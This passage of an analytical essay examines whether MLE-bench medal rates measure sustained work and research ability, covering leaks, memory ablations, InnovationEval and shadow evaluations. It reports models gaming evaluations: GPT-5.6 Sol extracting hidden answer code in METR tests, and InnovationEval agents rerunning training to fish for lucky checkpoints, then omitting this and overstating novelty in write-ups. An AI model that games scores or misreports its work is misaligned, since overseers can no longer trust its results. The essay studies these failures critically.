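or 5.6 percentage points. The square root is the typical luck of one version, and 1.54 is how many times that amount the luckiest of ten can expect. Fresh sweeps of the chosen version would remove the part of this error that comes from luck in single runs. They would not remove the part that comes from a version suiting these particular competitions, because the competitions stay the same.

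Tuning isn't always a problem, since an agent that learns to estimate how long its code will take improves on any task. A built-in list of models that have worked well on these competitions is more doubtful. According to the complaint about the leaderboard, MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0 come with such recommendations. BenMyoung describes CobraAgent as a recombination of Dalpha's commercial modules, "tuned for the MLE-Bench setting", but doesn't say which competitions the team used to tune it.

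Chan and colleagues foresaw the problem and supplied seven extra competitions for development. These are useful for catching crashes and invalid files, but there are too few to compare versions of an agent. A change that raises the medal rate by five percentage points would add only about a third of a medal each time the agent runs all seven. A team that wants to measure small improvements will be tempted to use the benchmark's 75 competitions instead, and Chan and colleagues don't ask developers to report which competitions they used for development.

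New competitions would help with both tuning and contamination, at least until developers and models have seen them. Chan and colleagues suggest adding some regularly. *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning research competitions, is also meant to keep growing. A private set would stay useful for longer, but outsiders couldn't inspect it for flaws like the gesture leak, which an outside team found.

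Comparing an agent's medal rates on old and new competitions requires many tasks. If the agent wins medals in about 60% of competitions, the standard error of the difference between 75 old competitions and 25 new ones is 11 points, so only a drop of more than about 22 points would be clear. With 75 new ones, the drop would still have to exceed 16 points. Even a clear drop may occur because the new competitions are harder.

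A second model could control for that. Researchers could run two models in the same scaffold on the old and new tasks, one trained before the new competitions closed and the other trained after the winners had published their methods. Both models could have seen the old solutions, but only the later one could have seen the new ones. If the later model's lead were much larger on the new tasks, contamination would be a likely reason.

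### Medal rates without the doubtful tasks and entries

Published medal rates don't show which agents won medals in the four leaky competitions, so the results below are given as ranges. The low end assumes that the agent won a medal in all four, and the high end assumes that it won none.

| Agent | Reported, all 75 (%) | Without the four leaky competitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | 17.1 | 12.5 to 18.1 |
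| MLEvolve | 61.3 | 59.2 to 64.8 |
| Disarray | 77.8 | 76.5 to 82.2 |

MLEvolve is a good choice for judging the overall rise, because its code is public and the complaint about the leaderboard reports finding no test-set feedback in it. In the least favourable case, the medal rate still rose by 41 points, from 18.1% for o1-preview to 59.2% for MLEvolve. Excluding all 11 competitions with known issues, the least favourable case is a rise from 20.1% to 54.7%. The large increase since 2024 therefore doesn't depend on the leaks, or on Disarray, LoongFlow, Famou-Agent or Leeroo.

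The four leaks also can't explain large differences in controlled comparisons. They can produce a gap of at most 5.3 points, and *MARS* led AIRA-dojo by 18 with the same model and hardware. The agent in *ScienceFlow* led its best rival by 4.9 points, a gap the leaks could produce if one agent had used all of them and the other none.

The 77.8% can't be treated as an ordinary medal rate, and the apparent breakthrough on the high-complexity competitions isn't established either. Disarray reported 71.1% on those competitions and CobraAgent 62.2%, but questions about both results remain unanswered. The next best figure is 46.7%, or seven medals out of 15, from AIBuildAI, an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and has no public code.

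Dropping tasks can't correct for contamination. All 75 competitions had finished by the summer of 2024, more than a year before the models behind the leading entries were released, so none of them is new to those models.

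## Whether a 24-hour run tests sustained work

A 24-hour limit doesn't establish that an agent can sustain a project, because the agent can fill 24 hours without doing anything that depends on what it did in the first hour. A day-long run might still show this ability, even on a familiar task, if the agent remembers what it tried, recovers from dead ends and builds on its results. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) claims this ability for its agent, ML-Master 2.0, and treats MLE-bench as a test of "ultra-long-horizon autonomy", the ability to hold a coherent strategy and keep correcting it over days or weeks.

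### Run time, human time and dependent decisions

The length of a task can mean how long the agent runs, how long a skilled person would need, or how many successive decisions depend on earlier results. On MLE-bench these can be very different. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to a low-complexity competition in under two hours, excluding model training, yet an agent may work on it for 24 hours. If each program trains for nine hours, the limit in the 2024 experiments, the agent finishes two in a day and makes only a couple of major decisions. On a small dataset it might write hundreds of programs in a day, most of them unrelated to the one it submits.

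METR, which made RE-Bench, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that the horizon does not measure how long a model runs continuously. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes or need two days of computing.

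Horizons have their own problems, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
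| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. A medal rate is less sensitive to how cheating is handled, since reclassifying one run on each of five competitions changes a sweep's result by at most 6.7 points.

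The agent in *ScienceFlow* won medals in 80.3% of runs on MLE-bench's low-complexity tasks, 74.6% on medium and 44.4% on high, the label for tasks estimated to take an engineer more than ten hours. These rates don't establish the agent's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), because the labels estimate the time to a sensible solution and don't measure how long engineers take to win a medal.

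### Who keeps the run going

An agent may work for 24 hours only because its scaffold keeps it running. AIDE's loop keeps prompting the model for programs until the run reaches the time limit or the cap on candidates, so the model never has to decide whether to continue.

MLAB and OpenHands let the model decide when to stop, and Chan and colleagues found that they often stopped early even though their prompts told them to use the full 24 hours. These runs used GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of how long a 2026 model would work before stopping on its own.

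Newer scaffolds mostly hide whether the model can sustain work on its own. In AIRA2, a worker decides when to submit a program, and the system then gives it another assignment. In *ScienceFlow*, if a worker replies without taking an action, which might end the run in a simpler agent, the system asks it where to resume. These designs are sensible for winning medals, but they make a day-long run evidence about the persistence of the whole system, and not much evidence about the model's.

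### Starting over or building on earlier work

An agent could spend a long run making many separate attempts and keep the best. The 2024 results gave little evidence that continuing one attempt was better than starting over. GPT-4o had a medal rate of 11.8% in single 100-hour runs and 17.0% with the best of six 24-hour runs. That comparison favours the separate runs, because they had 144 hours in total and the grader picked the best one using the hidden labels.

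Hambardzumyan and colleagues provide a better test with reduced versions of AIRA2. In one, all eight workers start every attempt from scratch, and the system submits the program that scores best on held-out validation data. In another, the workers share programs as usual, but the model writes each change in a single reply, without running code and correcting it. The table gives mean percentile ranks on MLE-bench-30, all with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

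| Version | GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2 | 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Every attempt from scratch | 8 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Single-step changes | 8 | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Full method, one worker | 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The workers that started from scratch improved by only 1.2 points in the last two days and ended at about the level of a single worker that built on its own programs. The full version's lead over them grew from 5.2 points at 3 hours to 7.8 at 24 hours and 10.8 at 72 hours. Each lead has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the last is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the growth is consistent with earlier work becoming more useful as it accumulated.

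The same figures give less support to the standard 24-hour run on one GPU as a test of sustained work. Eight workers starting from scratch for three hours reached 54.7, while one worker building on its own programs for a day reached 56.8, nearly the same score for the same 24 GPU-hours. For this agent, accumulated work seems to help mainly when there is more compute than MLE-bench normally allows. Even with eight GPUs for a day, the version that started from scratch won medals in 45.9% of runs, about four-fifths of the full version's 57.8%. Most of the full version's medals evidently don't require one attempt to learn from another, though a single attempt can still involve several rounds of testing and repair.

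The single-step version trailed the full one by 5.5 points at 3 hours, 3.2 at 24 and 2.3 at 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that working in several steps makes the agent faster but doesn't much improve the score it can eventually reach. Given time, the search makes up for the lack of steps within an attempt by passing each program's output and error messages to the next one. They suspect that multi-step work would matter more on tasks that require web browsing or other software. None of the three gaps is much larger than its standard error, so both the gaps and their narrowing are tentative. Still, a long chain of very short jobs does almost as well as an agent that can investigate a problem at length, which suggests that MLE-bench doesn't demand much sustained investigation.

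### A simple search against a complex one

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a model fairer or harder to attack. Every agent used the same language model (GPT-5.4) and code editor. Each run allowed 100 experiments and took about 29 hours on average. The score is the improvement over a starting program, as a fraction of the metric's full range.

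The simplest agent, Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which searches a tree of programs in four stages and keeps a journal of its findings, averaged 0.193. An agent using Monte Carlo tree search tied for last at 0.132.

The two agents nearly tied overall, but their scores differed widely on some tasks. On one task about learning from unlabelled images, Autoresearch scored 0.003 and The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.113. On another about training models privately, Autoresearch scored 0.054 and The AI Scientist v2 never beat the starting program. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works well when many small changes help, and stalls when most changes fail and progress requires a different approach. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once it stops improving, and it averaged 0.208. This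 supports their explanation, but they tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks that suggested the idea.

This result counts against complicated search rules, but not against building on earlier work. Autoresearch builds every change on the last successful one, so its final program may depend on a long series of earlier results. It has no way to go back to an older program or pursue several at once. Zou and colleagues also removed the agents' own editors and some supporting systems to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt the complex agents more than the simple one.

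### The case for long-term memory

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents fail at long tasks because details crowd out strategy. As logs and error messages pile up, the model's prompt fills and the reasons for earlier decisions get lost. ML-Master 2.0 therefore treats its history in different ways depending on age:

1. The agent writes a research plan with several directions and a few concrete suggestions for each, then tries the suggestions in parallel. It keeps the full code and output while that plan is active.
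2. When the plan is finished, a language model condenses the results into a short note, such as a finding that a certain feature hurts. The note replaces the raw logs, and the agent writes its next plan.
3. When the competition is over, the agent distils general lessons and stores them. At the start of a new competition it retrieves lessons from similar ones. Its practice on 407 other Kaggle competitions supplied the initial store.

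To test the parts, Zhu and colleagues removed one at a time and ran each version once on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite.

| Version | Medals | Medal rate (%) | Above human median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ML-Master 2.0 | 16 | 72.7 | 81.8 |
| Raw history in place of notes | 13 | 59.1 | 81.8 |
| No lessons from other competitions | 12 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| No repeated refinement of code | 5 | 22.7 | 36.4 |

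The last row shows that trial and error matters a great deal. The evidence that the notes help is weak. Even if the full version won all 13 medals that the raw-history version did, plus three more, two equally good versions would produce a split that lopsided about a quarter of the time. The raw-history version also kept everything by design, so the comparison is between two ways of storing the past. The lessons from other competitions made a slightly larger difference, but they were prepared before the run, so their benefit isn't evidence of sustained work during it.

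Zhu and colleagues also report that, in the contest on requests for free pizza, the notes cut the longest prompt from over 200,000 tokens to about 70,000. The agent won a medal there during its fourth plan, but the contest has a known label leak, so the shorter prompt is better evidence than the medal.

*MLEvolve* describes a similar division. After each working program, the agent stores the plan, the result and an analysis, and it searches these records before planning the next change. If a branch stops improving, the agent reviews recent attempts there and may later borrow from the best programs in other branches. In a test on nine competitions, the medal rate fell from 66.7% to 44.4% without the stored records, and by the same amount without MLEvolve's built-in list of recommended models. That drop is equivalent to two competitions, so it could reflect a large benefit from memory or a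 small one combined with bad luck.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* isolates memory more carefully by keeping one agent fixed and changing only how it records its past, across 100 attempts on each of ten MLE-bench competitions. The prompt can hold 32,000 tokens. The baseline fills the space for history with the most recent attempts and drops the rest. Folding keeps a short digest of every attempt and lets the agent reopen any attempt in full. Compaction merges older attempts into one running summary. Scores run from 0 (a do-nothing submission) to 100 (gold).

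| Model | Recent attempts only | Digest of every attempt | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.1 | 89.7 | 86.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 |

Digests helped all three models, closing roughly a fifth to a quarter of the remaining distance to gold in each case, though the gain looks smaller for the stronger models. The timing of the improvements also fits an effect of memory. In the first ten attempts, when there was little to remember, about 35% of attempts set a new best score with all three methods. After that, the rate was 12.0% with digests, 10.2% with recent attempts only and 9.7% with a running summary. On average, the agent could see records of 42 past attempts with digests and about six in the baseline.

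The study's results apply less directly to ordinary MLE-bench runs because the agent received a graded score after every submission, apparently from the benchmark's test data. An agent that remembers 42 attempts also remembers their scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting the test set.

*ScienceFlow* provides the best evidence that an agent on MLE-bench can benefit from returning to its earlier work. Its agent saves its whole workspace, including trained models, whenever it produces a result, and can later resume from any saved state. Over three sweeps of MLE-bench Lite, the agent won medals in 80.3% of attempts with this ability and 66.7% without it. The difference, three medals per sweep, is large compared with the variation between sweeps.

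In one run, for example, the task was to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. When more neural network experiments stopped helping, the agent returned to an earlier state and trained decision-tree models on features the networks had already computed. It later abandoned another unsuccessful approach in the same way. The validation error fell from 0.110 to 0.060, and the test scores, which the agent never saw, also improved. This is sustained work in a meaningful sense, although the reuse the paper describes involves only six saved states in a 24-hour run.

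### Measuring persistence directly

The simplest measurement is progress per hour. Zou and colleagues calculate the share of an agent's total improvement that comes in the second half of the run. For a score *P* and a run of length *T*, this is

$$L=\frac{P(T)-P(T/2)}{P(T)-P(0)}$$

The share of improvement made in the second half of a run averaged 30% for The AI Scientist v2 and 19% for Autoresearch. In the memory study it was about 7%, with MLE-bench scores rising by 41.6 points in the first half and 2.9 in the second. However, that study's starting programs were deliberately weak, which made early gains easy. A high share isn't necessarily good, since an agent can get one by starting slowly, and Zou and colleagues found no association between the share and final performance. An agent's lead over the same agent restarted from scratch with the same total budget is more informative. AIRA2,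 for example, led by 5.2, 7.8 and 10.8 points.

Recovery after failure needs a similar control, because a long enough search will sometimes succeed by luck. *ScienceFlow* shows one way to do this. It examines seven points in a run where the agent made two choices: whether to keep its current work or return to a saved state, and whether to extend that line of work or change direction. From each point, the study replayed all four combinations three times, for four hours each time. The agent's original choice had the best average result, or tied for it, at five of the seven points. Random choice would do that well only about 1% of the time if there were no ties. Because all seven points come from a single run on one competition, the result mainly shows that the method is practical.

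Researchers could test whether an agent uses its earlier findings by counting how often it repeats failed experiments. They could also replace its notes partway through the run with notes of the same length from a different competition. If the results were no worse, its own notes weren't helping much.

Resetting an agent's memory mid-run would answer the question most directly. Researchers could stop a run after 12 hours, copy its state, and continue for another 12 hours in four ways:

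1. The agent continues with everything intact.
2. It keeps its best program but loses its notes and all other attempts.
3. It keeps its notes but loses its programs and trained models.
4. It starts over, with the earlier best program available only as a fallback submission.

If the first version did no better than the fourth, the second half of the run would amount to another independent attempt. If it beat the fourth but not the second, the agent would be improving a good program but gaining little from the rest of its history. Ten such experiments on each of the 22 Lite competitions would take 13,200 GPU-hours on one GPU per run, or about $26,000 at $2 an hour before model fees. A version in which the scaffold never prompts the model to continue would also be worth adding, to record when the model stops on its own.

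## Whether competition results carry over to research

Every MLE-bench run, however long, starts with the problem already chosen. In the dog breed competition, the agent gets a question, about 9,200 labelled photographs and a formula for the score. Researchers usually have to choose a question worth their time, find data that could answer it, and decide what result would count as an answer. Other entrants' results also show that a Kaggle problem can be solved, while someone working on a new question may spend months on an idea that was never going to work.

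Tests of research agents take away these advantages to different degrees, and agents do worse as more of them disappear.

### A live contest and published research tasks

In March 2026, an entry built largely by language models won a Kaggle contest on predicting which customers would leave a telecom company. Chris Deotte, a participant, describes the win in NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026). NVIDIA has an interest in the account because the post recommends its processors and software. Three models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting predictive models in four layers.

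Deotte chose the overall method. He had the agents explore the data, build simple models, create better input features, and then combine the best models, a sequence from a playbook for Kaggle Grandmasters. His sample prompts specify the type of model to train and the files to save. If the language model can't run code, the person runs it and pastes back the output. The win is therefore evidence of what an expert can do with agents, whereas MLE-bench tests agents alone.

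The contest avoids two of MLE-bench's problems. Nobody had published a winning solution for a model to have memorized, and the test answers weren't on the entrants' computers. But it belongs to Kaggle's practice series, which also supplied two of the three MLE-bench competitions where the top score is barely above the median. First place in such a contest can depend on a tiny difference in score, and one win can't establish how often the method works.

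The 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench are somewhat closer to research, since they come from machine-learning papers in fields such as language modelling, bioinformatics and forecasting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that AIRA2 beat the best published result on six of them. If we treat the tasks as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for that 30% success rate is about 15% to 52%.

AIRA2's six wins over every published result can't be compared directly with its 72.2% medal rate on MLE-bench-30, because beating every published result is more like finishing first than winning bronze. The six wins are good evidence that AIRA2's skill extends beyond Kaggle. However, each task supplies a problem and a score, and a model may have been trained on the papers that the tasks come from.

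### Inventing a method

An agent can win a Kaggle medal by choosing and tuning methods that people invented. *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning, tests invention more directly. The agent has to improve one component of a system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other scales. Current agents are far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and tuning is easier for them than invention. In the older *MLRC-Bench*, the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry, but it used an experimental Gemini model long out of date.

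Newer models can sometimes come up with new ideas when feedback is fast. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a challenge to train a small image classifier in as little time as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Anthropic's Fable added new ideas to a stronger existing solution. Each training run is so short that the test repeats every solution 200 times to measure it.

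InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a harder test of invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first round, in which agents had to develop a new technique for post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text. The technique had to beat a strong existing baseline. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

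Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and blocked internet access. That is more computing for one problem than the 1,800 GPU-hours that a default sweep of MLE-bench uses for 75. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{agent's score}-\text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score}-\text{baseline score}}$$

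If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent with 51.5 would have achieved 15%.

| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 35% on a generous reading, 15% after adjustments |
| Fable 5 | none | no real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | probably in its training data | highest score, but still below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | probably in its training data | tried SDPO, then gave it up |
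| Fable 5, separate test | full text supplied | still below SDPO |

The 35% figure for Sol is too favourable because its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

Epoch also excluded gains that both models had made by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training results vary by chance, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method does nothing. The logs show that both models recognised this problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated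 how new the methods were, so anyone using such an agent would have to check its results carefully.

Astra and Fable 5 both fell short even though they knew about SDPO. Astra searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" and built its method from a partial copy, so it didn't have to think of the central idea, and Fable 5 had the full paper. If a high medal rate on MLE-bench measured general skill at implementing known methods, we might expect frontier models to do better. Post-training a language model may require different skills from most Kaggle problems, in which case the medal rate is a poor guide to work that AI companies care about a great deal.

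Several features of the test make it a harsh one. It covers a single method, which Epoch could choose because its inventors had succeeded. Many human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it too, and Epoch's comparison is with one successful paper, not a typical attempt. Fable 5 may also have been at a particular disadvantage, since Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

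### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations, which, unlike InnovationEval, gave the agent no number to improve. They gave an agent the main question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the original paper wasn't public, the agent couldn't find the answer online or remember it from training.

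One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that TabPFN, a model for tables, was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, GPU credits, a computer and full web access. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted because the first drafts fell short of the agents' own standard.

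| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The overall scores mean "reject" and "strong reject". The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

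The agents' problems began when their ideas ran into difficulty. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours because the first gave encouraging results. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small experiments and artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it chose to argue that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't prove that every attempt would fail.

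Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and access to three outside reviewing tools. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

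They also left most of their money unspent. The two runs used $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) reports similar impatience and poor use of resources in older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.

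A rerun of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the opposite budget problem. The agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing. It improved by finding and using a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. The failures are therefore unlikely to come only from OpenClaw or Opus 4.8.

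On MLE-bench, a scaffold such as AIDE handles many of the decisions that went wrong here, including when to continue and when to go back. An agent can therefore win medals without recognising on its own that a whole approach has failed.

The study has serious limits. It covers two questions, and each final paper had one main reviewer, who had already answered the question in a different way and knew that an AI system had written the paper. Kirgis and colleagues repaired a fault in the scaffold that forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its memory at each reset. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed. The original authors had months to do their work, though they helped set the agents' budgets, which they thought would be enough for one question.

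Reviewer bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. One extra point would still have left both papers in the lower half of the six-point scale, and AI reviewers with no competing method raised many of the same objections. The sample of only two papers is a bigger concern. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, the collaborators' median forecast, would fail twice in a row about half the time.

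The agents were also more honest than those in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden results or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more attractive, and the agents dropped several appealing claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because InnovationEval gave agents a score they could inflate, but the models and tasks were also different.

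### Daily work at OpenAI

Most research work falls between a Kaggle contest and an unsupervised six-day project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real tasks inside the company without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are OpenAI's estimates of its own products' performance.

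The rates vary greatly by type of work. The figures below for technical questions and for building environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Estimated success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29 |
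| Writing code to run finished models | 25 |

The 29% matters most for comparison with MLE-bench. Building an evaluation environment means deciding what to measure, preparing the data and writing the scoring code, which Chan and colleagues did before any agent saw a competition. OpenAI's agents are thus fairly unreliable at producing the kind of setup that an MLE-bench agent is given.

OpenAI warns that part of the 23-point rise in the average success rate may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The success rate is 54 points higher for monitoring training runs than for writing code to run models. If both rates stayed the same, roughly 43% of all the work would have to move from writing that code to monitoring to produce the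 whole rise. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, so the agents probably did improve. Researchers may also have handed over easier tasks within each category, which would exaggerate the improvement, or harder ones, which would hide some of it.

People still supply most of the direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agent use at OpenAI grew across all stages of research between January and August, but agents were still rarely used for high-level planning. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited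 people with all of their central ideas.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, sees the OpenAI data as a reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones common in everyday work. His argument is about METR's task horizon, but it applies at least as well to MLE-bench, where a program scores every task.

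Agents could speed up AI research a great deal even if they can't run a project alone. METR has estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports these estimates second-hand in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and some of the findings behind METR's conclusions are redacted.

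Amdahl's law gives a sense of what such a figure would require. Suppose AI assistance alone made research 1.5 times as fast. Even if agents did their share of the work instantly, that share would have to be at least

$$1-\frac{1}{1.5}\approx 0.33$$

or a third of the time that research used to take. Coding, running experiments and monitoring them could plausibly make up that much. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with the rejections in the shadow evaluations, and a high medal rate might help to predict this kind of acceleration even if it says little about independent research.

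### Measuring the link

How well medal rates predict research ability is unknown. Measuring this requires testing the same agents on both competitions and research. Hambardzumyan and colleagues came close by running AIRA2 on MLE-bench-30 and AIRS-Bench, but results from one agent can't show whether agents that win more medals also do better research, and every AIRS-Bench task has a score. The agents in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations used different scaffolds from the leading MLE-bench entries, so their results can't be matched with medal rates either.

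There is a practical obstacle to testing the leading MLE-bench agents on open-ended questions, which is that their search depends on a score. AIRA2 ranks its existing programs by score. If there are *K* of them, the one in place *k* gets a weight *w*, and its chance of becoming the next starting point is its share of the total weight:

$$\frac{w_k}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K},\qquad w_k=(K+1-k)^{1/T}$$

The setting *T* controls how strongly AIRA2 favours the best programs. With four programs and *T* = 1, the probabilities of selection are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from best to worst. Without scores, AIRA2 could not rank the programs to calculate these probabilities.

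However, the formula needs only a ranking, so an AI reviewer that could reliably tell better drafts from worse ones might be enough. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that a search signal doesn't have to be a number, as long as it reflects what the researcher cares about. Whether current AI reviewers are good enough is unclear. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but this doesn't show that it can tell better drafts from worse ones, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

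A study of the link could work as follows:

1. Choose about 15 agents with a wide range of medal rates. Include several scaffolds that run on the same model.
2. Run each agent three times on the MLE-bench competitions without known label leaks, using the same hardware and no test-set feedback.
3. Give each agent the same ten unpublished research questions, with equal time, hardware and model credit. Supply the same AI reviewer to every scaffold that needs a ranking.
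4. Ask three experts to grade each paper without telling them who wrote it. Mix in papers by human researchers who worked under the same limits, and ask the experts to guess which are which, since an agent's prose may give it away.
5. Compare medal rates with research grades across all the agents, then separately among those that share a model.

The last step is important because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so medal rates and research grades could rise together even if skill at Kaggle contributed nothing to research.

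Several graders are necessary because reviews are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Such noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_{\text{medals}}\times R_{\text{research}}}$$

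Each *R* is a reliability, the share of the variation between agents that reflects real differences rather than chance. Suppose the reliability is 0.95 for medal rates and 0.75 for average research grades. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as about 0.68. With 15 agents, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation, but the 95% range around the observed value would run from about 0.25 to 0.88. The study could therefore detect a strong link but not measure it precisely. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would need about 42 agents for the same chance of detecting it.

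Even the smaller version would be expensive. With fifteen agents and ten questions, there would be 150 papers. At $3,000 of model credit each, these could cost up to $450,000, plus GPU time and 450 expert reviews.

A cheaper experiment would keep the model fixed and change one part of its scaffold that is known to affect the medal rate. ScienceFlow's agent, for example, won fewer medals on MLE-bench Lite when it couldn't return to saved states of its work. Researchers could give the versions with and without this feature the same unpublished questions and have experts grade the results blind. The feature has a reasonable chance of helping, since the agents in the shadow evaluations rarely returned to earlier ideas. If it raised medal rates but not research grades, that would be direct evidence that some of what wins Kaggle medals doesn't carry over to research.
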